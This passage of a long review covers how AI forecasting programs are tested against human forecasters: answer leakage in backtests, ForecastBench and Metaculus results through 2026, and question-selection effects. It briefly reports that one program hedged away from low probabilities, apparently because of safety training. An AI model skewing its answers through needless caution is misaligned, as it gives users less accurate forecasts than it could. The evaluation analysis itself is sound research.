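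To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or answers. The last result is close to a worst case, because they chose questions with known leaks and removed the clean pages, whereas a real program would read a mixture. On average, fewer than five of the hundred or so pages per question had strong clues, so a program that read ten at random would miss them on more than half of these questions. Real programs are more likely to find them because they look for the most relevant pages, and a page with the answer is very relevant.

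Testers can add more filters. The program in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines the search engine's date limit with a language model that looks for leaks, date limits on its other tools, and a block on the sites that will settle the question. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks individual claims as the model writes and makes it rewrite anything that depends on later information. These measures should reduce leakage, but discarding updated pages can still make a program look more accurate than it is, as it could with FiveThirtyNine's filter.

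### What the search engine puts first

Leakage can occur even if a program reads only old pages, because later events influence which of those pages Google shows today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the first known Covid-19 cases, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel that made the date famous came in 2023. With the same limit, "June 18" returned pages about the date but nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that day in 1815.

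Search rankings can easily skew a forecast about a past event. After Israel attacks Iran, for example, people read and link to the articles that predicted it, while articles that dismissed the idea fall in the rankings or disappear. A program that reads the top ten results will then find mostly articles predicting an attack, and its forecast will move towards what happened. A filter that looks for later facts won't catch this, because the articles were written before the attack.

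Nobody has measured how much this leakage improves scores. Paleka and colleagues only strongly suspect it in some of their examples, because nobody can run Google as it was in 2018 to see what it would have returned. The effect is probably small for obscure questions and larger for the famous events that forecasting platforms often ask about.

### Questions that give away the answer

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a 2025 backtest includes the question because it has already resolved, the answer must be No. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was Yes.

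Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had resolved early like this. In PROPHET, a test set from Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. A program gains only if it is told or infers that it is in a backtest, or if its developers tuned it on questions chosen in the same way. Otherwise it has no more reason to expect an early resolution than the crowd had. If the crowd's forecast was 50% on those 3.8% of questions and the program worked out the answers, its average score would improve by almost 0.01, which isn't trivial.

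The problem is worse when a language model writes the questions from news reports after the event, because the reports cover things that happened, often in odd detail. One such question, from a set by Hui Dai and colleagues, asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a forecaster who understands how the questions were made should answer Yes.

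Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of these questions, without giving it any articles, and tested it on later questions. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the wording of ordinary platform questions reveals little about their answers. A simple remedy for early resolutions is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

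### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

ForecastBench avoids most of these giveaways by collecting its questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater tested their program on old ForecastBench rounds and reported that it "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". This was the most careful claim of expert-level forecasting up to that time.

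The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents, each using OpenAI's model o3. Each agent decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the agents, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs its own searches to settle them. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the program uses that forecast. Otherwise it averages the ten agents' probabilities. Finally, Platt scaling moves the probability away from 50%.

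On 498 questions from July 2024, the program had a Brier score of 0.1076, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110. On a later version of the benchmark with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Alur and colleagues took leakage much more seriously than Phan and colleagues did. They blocked prediction markets and pages that change constantly, such as share-price histories and chess players' Wikipedia entries. They also had a language model check the search results for later information, then checked a sample of 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks in the sample and raised 65 false alarms. From this, they estimated that 1.65% of search results contained a leak.

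They then looked at how much the leaks could have helped. Before the supervisor and Platt scaling, the program scored 0.1159. Removing everything the checker had flagged changed this to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags gave 0.1166. The checker missed about a third of the leaks, but if those were no more useful than the ones it caught, they made almost no difference either.

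That "if" matters because the checker looked for explicit signs, such as a reference to the outcome or to later news, and could not detect when a search engine had put the right old articles first. Another figure in the report gives a rough upper limit on all leakage through search. The averaged forecasts scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it, so unless searching without leaks made the forecasts worse, leaks cannot have contributed more than the difference of 0.009. Losing about 0.0034 would erase the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters, and losing the full 0.009 would put it behind them, though still well ahead of the general public's 0.1451.

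It is harder to rule out that o3 remembered answers from its training. Alur and colleagues give its training cutoff as October 2023 in one place and 31 May 2024 in another. Both dates are before the questions, but the later one is less than two months before them, and OpenAI released o3 only in April 2025, after many of the events. There is no direct evidence that o3 remembered any of the answers. But the methods that Zhang and Stadie published the following year (Stadie also worked on the AIA Forecaster) could not reliably detect an effect ten times as large as the program's lead.

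In one of the report's side experiments, Alur and colleagues ran a backtest on a different set of 1,610 questions, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b instead of o3. It beat every other model they tried, but they called the result a mirage after finding that 17% of its searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the test. A low leakage rate with one model therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with another, even with similar search tools, because each model writes its own queries.

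The backtest makes it likely that the AIA Forecaster was close to superforecasters in accuracy on these questions, but it can't show which was more accurate. The team also forecast 64 markets that had not yet closed, which rules out leakage, but no superforecasters took part in that test.

### Frozen archives

A more thorough remedy is to save web pages before the events happen and let the program search only the saved copies. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, 2025) introduced an early test of this kind for AI forecasters. Saved copies can't change, which solves the problem of updated articles. But according to El Lahib and colleagues, the first version still used live Google searches to rank the saved pages, so later events could affect the ranking.

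Several newer tests use Common Crawl News, a public archive that records when its software collected each news article. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the archive's monthly snapshots because online search was too unreliable for backtests. The collection date is the safest one to use, since a copy saved on 3 March can't contain news from 4 March. Publishers' own dates are much less reliable, and ranged from 1995 to 2029 in the 17.4 million articles behind *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026). That study used collection dates instead, and none of the 10,000 articles its searches returned broke the time limit.

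Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a similar archive of 18.8 million articles, but they use the collection date only when the publisher gives no date. An article published on 1 March, updated on 15 March and collected on 20 March could therefore enter the test dated 1 March with the update included. They screen for revealed outcomes, which should catch the worst cases. Their search ranking should leak less than Google's, because the model that matches articles to searches came out in 2025, before the test events of March to June 2026.

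All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the prices on Polymarket. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, where lower is better, the best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. This doesn't show that the models' judgement is worse, because traders could use official data, social media and anything else they found, while the models had only the archived news. Ye and colleagues reduced this handicap by keeping only questions that the archive covered well, but a frozen archive still tends to make a model look weaker than it would be with the whole web.

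*FutureSim* (2026) cuts the program off from the web completely, which limits what it can read. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to keep some of the web's breadth. For each search, at least half the results come from an archive and the rest from live pages that have passed a check for later information. This gives the program more to read, but the live pages may still contain later information that the check missed.

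Archives can largely stop searches from leaking answers if testers use collection dates and an old enough ranking model. But the model being tested may already have learned the outcomes, so the questions still have to come from after its training. Paleka and colleagues found that companies now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves fewer resolved questions for testing each one, and most of those are about the near future. Wildman planned to keep adding new questions for this reason. There may be hardly any resolved questions for a model released last week. The alternative is a live test, which asks about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that no training data can contain their outcomes.

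## Results from live tests, 2024 to 2026

AI programs have competed with strong human forecasters in live tests since mid-2024, mainly on ForecastBench, in Metaculus' contests between bots and Pro forecasters, and in the Metaculus Cup. The humans were clearly ahead until at least mid-2025. A year later, the best programs were roughly level with them.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute gives AI models 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting platform owned by the research organisation RAND. Examples from September 2025 include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 H5 bird flu cases before 2026.

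The other half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with figures from Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance, two collections of economic statistics, and ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. The same September round included questions about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in December. The models receive a recent value of the figure with each question.

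The institute scores the two halves separately and averages the two scores. Its Baseline leaderboard is for plain models with a simple prompt and no tools. On its Tournament leaderboard, developers can use any method, including web searches, extra training and several models at once. Outside teams have been able to enter the Tournament leaderboard since October 2025. The scores below come from that leaderboard.

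The superforecasters on the leaderboard made their forecasts in July 2024. Most of the models came later and answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each question was before it can compare the models with the superforecasters.

For market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score. If the price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the question was hard for everyone, and the adjustment reduces the penalty for a forecaster who also said 90%. For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model that splits every score into two parts:

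score of forecaster i on question j ≈ aᵢ + bⱼ

Here a is larger for worse forecasters and b is larger for harder questions. Suppose GPT-4 scores 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on questions they share, and GPT-4.5 later scores 0.03 better than GPT-4 on a different set. Under the statistical model, GPT-4.5 is then 0.02 worse than the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

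A new entry has to wait 50 days to join the leaderboard, because the institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that many days of forecasts. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The institute has since added a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks entries on dataset questions only, once at least 225 of them have resolved. That usually takes about ten days.

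### From a clear gap to likely parity

When ForecastBench began in 2024, the superforecasters came first and the median forecast of the general public came second, ahead of every AI model. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always saying 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.131, so the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger than the remaining gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

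GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 is a poor guide to its own judgement, since on market questions it mostly repeated the price it was shown. But the score also understates what AI could do at the time. The institute gave its models basic prompts and no news, and expected programs with search and better prompts to forecast more accurately.

In February 2026 the superforecasters still led overall. They also had a wide lead on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which gives scores of 0.40 for the superforecasters and 0.59 for the nearest AI entrant. These are presumably misprints for 0.040 and 0.059, because even 0.40 would be far worse than the score for answering 50% to every question.

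The programs then caught up quickly, matching the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up on the benchmark as a whole. It named entries from the start-up Cassi AI, Elon Musk's company xAI, and Google DeepMind.

Cassi's program had the best score of any AI entry. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. Apart from the use of several models, this is similar to what FiveThirtyNine did in 2024.

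"Parity" here means the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the programs and the superforecasters. If Cassi's program and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up by chance about 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 15% and 16% for xAI's two entries and 14% for Google DeepMind's. The superforecasters were still in the top row of the table the institute posted on Twitter, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces.

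On market questions alone, Cassi's program ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no identified AI entry had done before. An anonymous entry also did so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often involve new, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up many figures. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and the top three came from a company called Torchcast. Until shortly before, only a Google DeepMind entry had ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

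The institute cautioned that its comparison depends on forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, and that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable with time. It added that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Because many of the entries' margins of error overlap substantially, the institute said the results fit AI and superforecasters being equally accurate better than they fit AI being ahead.

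A new round of superforecaster predictions would largely remove the first of these problems, and the institute promised one for autumn 2026. It does not seem to have published any results from that round by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench, although he had recently talked to people at the institute.

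The current leaderboard uses a "Brier Index", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. These percentages can't be compared directly with the October 2025 scores of 0.081 and 0.101.

### How Metaculus matches bots against Pros

ForecastBench compares programs with people who answered different questions two years earlier. Metaculus gives programs and people the same questions at the same time, in a tournament series it now calls FutureEval.

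In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 scored questions. A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed an hour and a half later. Ten Pros had three days to answer each of 99 of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. The bots made their forecasts in the last hour and a half of the three days. Only the forecasts standing at the close counted, so both sides could use the same news.

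The ten Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, so they worked more like a team than like ten separate forecasters. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Just over half were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US government would still designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it did). Others required a probability distribution over a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, or over several options, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

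Metaculus then forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered. Choosing them by their results on the Pros' questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The comparison uses the logarithmic score. For each question,

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(probability from bots / probability from Pros)

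where both probabilities are the ones that the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros gave it 66%, the score is −9.5. Zero means a tie, and a negative average means that the Pros did better.

The third column of the table converts these averages into probabilities. It shows the probability the bots would typically have given the true outcome on a question where the Pros gave it 70%.

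| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when Pros gave 70% | Clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

### The bots catch up

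The bots did not gain on the Pros during the first four seasons, and they scored worst in the last two. This surprised Metaculus, because the models behind the bots were improving. But each season had only about a hundred shared questions, and the margins of error were so wide that the bots' real level could have been about −15 throughout.

The jump to −1.25 is much too large to be that kind of noise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026, compared with −28.63 to −11.41 for April to June 2025. The bots also competed in autumn 2025, but the series has no comparison with Pros for that season, so it is unclear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

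The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). A year earlier, they had been far behind on all three types. The spring comparison included only nine multiple-choice questions, so these breakdowns are rough.

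Metaculus published the summer results on 1 December 2026. The Pro team won again, by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap is so small that either side could be the better one. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance.

Wilson also ranked the ten Pros and all the bots individually. The Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. In spring they had taken nine of the top ten, and only one Pro had ranked below a bot.

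Bots probably gain more than Pros from pooling forecasts, which would explain why the teams were so close even if the best individuals are still human. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or a little better. The Pros read one another's forecasts before settling on their own, so each Pro's forecast already includes some of the benefit of pooling, and taking the median afterwards adds less.

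The individual rankings also depend on how many questions each bot answered, because Metaculus ranks by total score. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in the spring ranking after answering 71 of the 99 questions. By average score it would have been fifth, behind four Pros, though it might not have kept up that average on the questions it didn't answer.

Adding bots to a team stops helping at about ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, close to the top ten's score two years earlier. The median of a large group depends mostly on its typical members, and the typical bot is still much weaker than a Pro.

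### Why the bots improved

Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots with the same simple prompt but different models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds. Each bot searches for news, runs the prompt five times, and combines the answers. The prompt is about 30 lines long and includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly and an instruction to describe how the question could resolve either way.

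In the first four tournaments, bots that consisted of a leading model and a short prompt placed fourth, sixth, first and second, so elaborate scaffolds brought little advantage. By spring 2026 the best of these simple bots placed only 18th, because other developers were using equally good models and had learned to build more scaffolding around them.

In its May 2026 review, Metaculus concluded that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a lead of 5 to 11 points equals roughly six months to a year of progress.

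Better models still matter a great deal. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at their standard setting and again with longer reasoning, and all eight forecast better with longer reasoning. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered its survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version.

Money seems to matter less. Seven of the top ten bots in spring came from hobbyists. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research at once. In one of them, it takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question and has a model read them. In autumn 2025, prize-winning bots typically made about 28 language model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question.

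### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and programs compete individually on one leaderboard. Anyone can enter, and new questions appear every week. Metaculus (2026) offers $5,000 in prizes for the current season, which runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027.

AI programs have risen in the Cup's rankings. A program from Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn, which was at the time the best result for any AI. According to *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), an article on an AI news site, the autumn result put it ahead of 99% of the human entrants. In spring 2026 a program from another company, Preseen, came third.

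The summer 2026 Cup was the first that an AI won, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. The winner was probably a bot called Laertes. On 20 August, about a week before the next season began, it led with 660.6 points to 620.6 for the best human, who competes as benshindel. The final margin may have differed. Cassi and Mantic were fourth and fifth that day, and bots held five of the top ten places.

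Robert de Neufville compares results like these to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI doing well. The comparison seems fair, because the Cup has no team of Pros answering every question, and a program can outrank hundreds of occasional entrants while being only about average among the regulars, as happened in the autumn 2025 season.

The Cup is also no longer a clean contest between people and machines because, as de Neufville points out, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. A program's advantage is partly that it can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans.

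A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. He argues that people often rely on it when the full analysis would take too long, whereas a program can simply do the analysis. But he says the programs cannot read some web pages, are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

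### When people expected parity

Most predictions of when AI would catch up were too late, although they were about different events and some of them are still open.

| Prediction | Made | Event | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyler Cowen | Reported October 2025 | AI matches top human forecasters | In one to two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's trend line | October 2025 | Models match superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 |
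| Superforecasters (median) | Published February 2026 | AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 |
| AI experts (median) | Published February 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| General public (median) | Published February 2026 | The same | 2033 |
| Metaculus' trend line | May 2026 | Simple bots beat Pros | June 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | July 2026 | The best programs match top Pros | In about six months |

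Cowen's estimate held up well. By summer 2026, less than a year after the Forecasting Research Institute reported it, programs forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench and the Pro team on Metaculus.

The Forecasting Research Institute projected when AI would match superforecasters by fitting a straight line to the scores of the best models, which had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Separate lines for each question type projected June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month earlier than projected, and first ranked above them on market questions in July 2026, four months later than projected.

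This is an impressive record for such a simple method, but it makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it was. The institute had based its lines on plain models with basic prompts, while the programs that caught up in 2026 could use searches, several models and extra training. If these additions gave an advantage close to the nine months that Metaculus estimated, plain models were still behind in July.

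Metaculus' own trend line describes simple bots. In May 2026, the best of them was about 16 points behind the Pros on Metaculus' continuous leaderboard, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the line was projected to cross the Pros' level around June 2027. Metaculus called this a naive extrapolation. Progress might speed up or slow down, scaffolds add to the models' gains, and human forecasters are improving too. In one experiment with 991 participants, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasters 24–28% more accurate.

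In July, Astral Codex Ten extended the same graph to the current month and added nine months for scaffolding. This put the best programs at about 31 points and the top Pros at 36, which suggested parity around the end of the year. By November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal", but the case for "beat" rests mainly on the Cup, because the Pro team still finished narrowly ahead in the summer tournament and the superforecasters still led ForecastBench in July.

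Entrants in the summer 2025 Cup had also underestimated the programs, though over a much shorter period. At the start of the season they predicted that the best program would score 40% of the top human performers' average score, but Mantic's program scored more than 80%.

The survey of superforecasters, experts and the public led to a dispute about what the answers meant. It was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly about the future of AI. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting because they gave the earliest date.

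Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that many superforecasters had expected AI to beat the benchmark but had not thought this would mean much. In their written reasons, respondents mentioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that many questions favoured whoever could process the most data, and that with so many AI entries, one would eventually win by luck. The institute's full report included these doubts, but the blog post only described the significance of the achievement as "debated".

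Good Judgment is right that expecting a program to win a particular test is different from expecting it to be the better forecaster. It also argued that AI was still far behind on market questions, where judgement matters most, but within five months Cassi's program ranked above the superforecasters on those questions. One superforecaster in the survey had predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. That may still turn out to be true, since the survey was about beating the superforecasters, and by July no program had done that on ForecastBench as a whole.

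## Which questions are asked

The choice of questions can decide whether an AI or a human crowd wins, even when no answers leak. In a test from early 2024, an AI program almost tied with a human crowd on sports questions but did much worse than the crowd on questions about arts and recreation. A tester who asked only about sports could have reported that the program forecast about as well as the crowd.

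### The 177 questions

Phan and colleagues didn't explain in their announcement of FiveThirtyNine how they had chosen the 177 questions. Their only example was about Israel attacking Iran. When they posted *AI forecasting bots incoming* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether all 177 questions were on that subject, and another asked which topics the program had beaten the crowd on.

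Some of the missing detail appeared in the comments under the Manifold market about the claim. The team had kept only questions with at least about 20 forecasters. Critics thought 20 might be too few for a crowd to show its usual advantage, and pointed out that the filter didn't check whether those people had kept their forecasts up to date.

These details matter because the result was close. A lead of 0.7 percentage points over 177 questions amounts to about one question, so a slightly different filter could have put the crowd ahead.

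Critics also asked why the team had used so few questions when much larger sets existed. Hendrycks had helped create Autocast, which has thousands of questions, and Halawi, Zhang and colleagues had collected 48,754 from five platforms for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). But most of these would have been useless for testing GPT-4o. Autocast's questions ended in 2022, before the model's knowledge cutoff. Halawi and colleagues discarded questions that were vague, personal or little traded, which left 5,516 yes-or-no questions. Only 914 of those were recent enough for their own test, which used older models.

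When Halawi reran FiveThirtyNine's code, he found 324 questions that had opened after November 2023, so the team could probably have used many more than the 177 it did. A larger set would have made the result less sensitive to the filter.

There is no sign that Phan and colleagues chose unusually easy questions. They reported 87.0% accuracy for their crowd, and the crowd favoured the right answer on 86.6% of the Metaculus questions in Halawi and colleagues' test. This comparison assumes that both teams defined "accuracy" the same way.

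### When a program can choose its questions

Halawi and colleagues built a program that searched for news, had two versions of GPT-4 make three forecasts each, and combined the six. They tested it at up to five dates per question. On an older set of questions, the program had done relatively well when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found many articles. They then scored it on the test questions under each of these conditions.

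| Forecasts included | Program | Crowd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three of the five dates | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The program scored better than the crowd in two rows. With all three conditions, which covered 22% of the forecasts, its lead was a little over 1.5 standard errors. That is suggestive at best, and Halawi and colleagues say their standard errors are probably too small. The program and the crowd both scored only slightly better than always saying 50%, so neither predicted the answers to these questions well.

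On the older questions, when the crowd was unsure, the program scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 (lower is better). The program's lead of 0.047 fell to 0.002 on the test questions, which shows why testers who use a rule to choose questions should check that rule on new ones.

If the program matched the crowd on the half of the forecasts where the crowd was unsure, its whole deficit must have come from the other half. By rough arithmetic, the program scored about 0.12 on that half and the crowd about 0.05. Halawi and colleagues noticed that the program rarely gave very low probabilities, and suspected that the model's safety training had caused this hedging.

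Defenders of selective forecasting argue that people in forecasting contests also answer only the questions they like. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) repeats the argument and calls the result of selective forecasting a very slight win. The argument is a good reason to let a program skip questions when its opponent is one person who can also skip them, but it is weaker when the opponent is a crowd that has to answer everything.

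Choosing questions on which the crowd is unsure also limits how well the crowd can do. If a calibrated crowd gives probabilities between 30% and 70%, its expected Brier score is between 0.21 and 0.25, however skilled it is. If a tester instead chose questions on which the program is unsure, the crowd would probably look much better.

Selective forecasting is fair if the tester sets the rule for choosing questions in advance, scores both sides on the same questions, and makes no claims about other questions. Halawi and colleagues did this, and their result could help someone who already has the crowd's forecast decide when to consult an AI system as well. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's overall score slightly, from 0.149 to 0.146.

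The program's results varied by topic and platform, so a less careful tester could have reached a different conclusion from the same data by choosing which questions to count. The program nearly matched the crowd on sport, scoring 0.175 against 0.171, but did much worse on arts and recreation, scoring 0.221 against 0.146. It beat the crowd on questions from the platform INFER, scoring 0.247 against 0.310, but there were only four of those questions.

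### Easy questions and short horizons

Suppose a good forecaster and a poor one answer ten hard questions. The good forecaster gives 80% to the outcome they think more likely and is right eight times. The poor one says 50% every time. The tester then adds 30 questions about events that almost certainly won't happen, such as France leaving the United Nations this month. Both forecasters give each event a 1% chance, and none happens.

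| Questions | Good forecaster | Poor forecaster | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hard | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 |
| 30 easy | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| All 40 | 0.0401 | 0.0626 | 0.0225 |

The gap between their scores has shrunk to a quarter of its former size, though neither forecaster has changed and the good one's score is still 36% lower than the poor one's. If enough of the questions are easy, it is easy to pass any test that treats two forecasters as equal when their scores differ by less than a fixed amount.

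Near-certain questions can also widen the gap if one side gets them wrong. FiveThirtyNine gave a 65% chance to a jump in the dollar, while Metaculus gave it 1%. A few errors like that outweigh many good forecasts on hard questions. A test needs some near-certain questions to catch such mistakes, but readers should know how many there are.

Many question sets also contain far more events that don't happen than events that do. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that language models tended to guess that most events were unlikely, which scores well on such sets even without any forecasting skill. A program that always answers 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if 90% of the questions resolve No, but a much worse 0.41 if only half do.

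The time between forecast and outcome also matters. Many questions get easier near the deadline. For example, a minister still in office in the last week of a month will probably survive the month. But a forecaster has to notice the latest news and act on it, which early programs such as FiveThirtyNine did badly. Halawi and colleagues' program trailed the crowd by 0.024 at the first three dates and, by implication, by about 0.04 at the last two, so a tester could have made it look better or worse by changing the dates.

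### Questions that depend on one another

A test with hundreds of questions may depend on only a few events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that each of 30 share prices will be higher in a month. The forecaster's score will depend mostly on whether the stock market as a whole rises. If it rises and 24 of the shares rise too, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.20. If it falls and only six shares rise, the same forecasts get a worse score of 0.32.

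The same can happen with elections and wars. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a forecaster over several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one big event can't decide the result. They add that the periods need different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates. Otherwise a forecaster who guessed the 2024 US election correctly could benefit in every period after it.

Paleka and colleagues also report that 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions in 2024 came from the database ACLED. Many of these were about whether conflict would increase in a particular place. ACLED questions make up a smaller share of the final score, because market questions count for half of that score.

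### Questions that a program can look up

Good Judgment accepts in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that AI should do well on dataset questions. The company says nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do that. It also points out that developers now know the data sources and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters saw these questions for the first time in 2024.

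Good Judgment objects mainly to the market questions, which are supposed to test judgement. In July 2026, after an AI program had ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, the company replied in *Not So Fast* that some were "dataset questions in market clothing". It cited two examples from the institute's footnotes: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

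The climate question is the better example of a mechanical question, because by the middle of July a program can look up the temperatures so far and compare them with earlier years. Past goals also help in comparing Messi with Ronaldo, but the answer still depends on injuries, opponents and luck, so that question isn't obviously more mechanical than one about an election with good polling.

In 2024, 551 of the benchmark's 2,027 market questions were about sport, compared with 335 about politics and governance, according to Paleka and colleagues. Most of the sports questions came from Polymarket. The institute's July announcement doesn't break down the AI program's lead by topic, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from sports questions.

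The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that dataset questions favour programs, and says only that market questions "often" require judgement about new events. Including dataset questions also lets the benchmark produce more results, more quickly. Software can write as many of them as the institute needs, and published figures settle them. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, forecasters make up to eight forecasts on each dataset question but only one on each market question.

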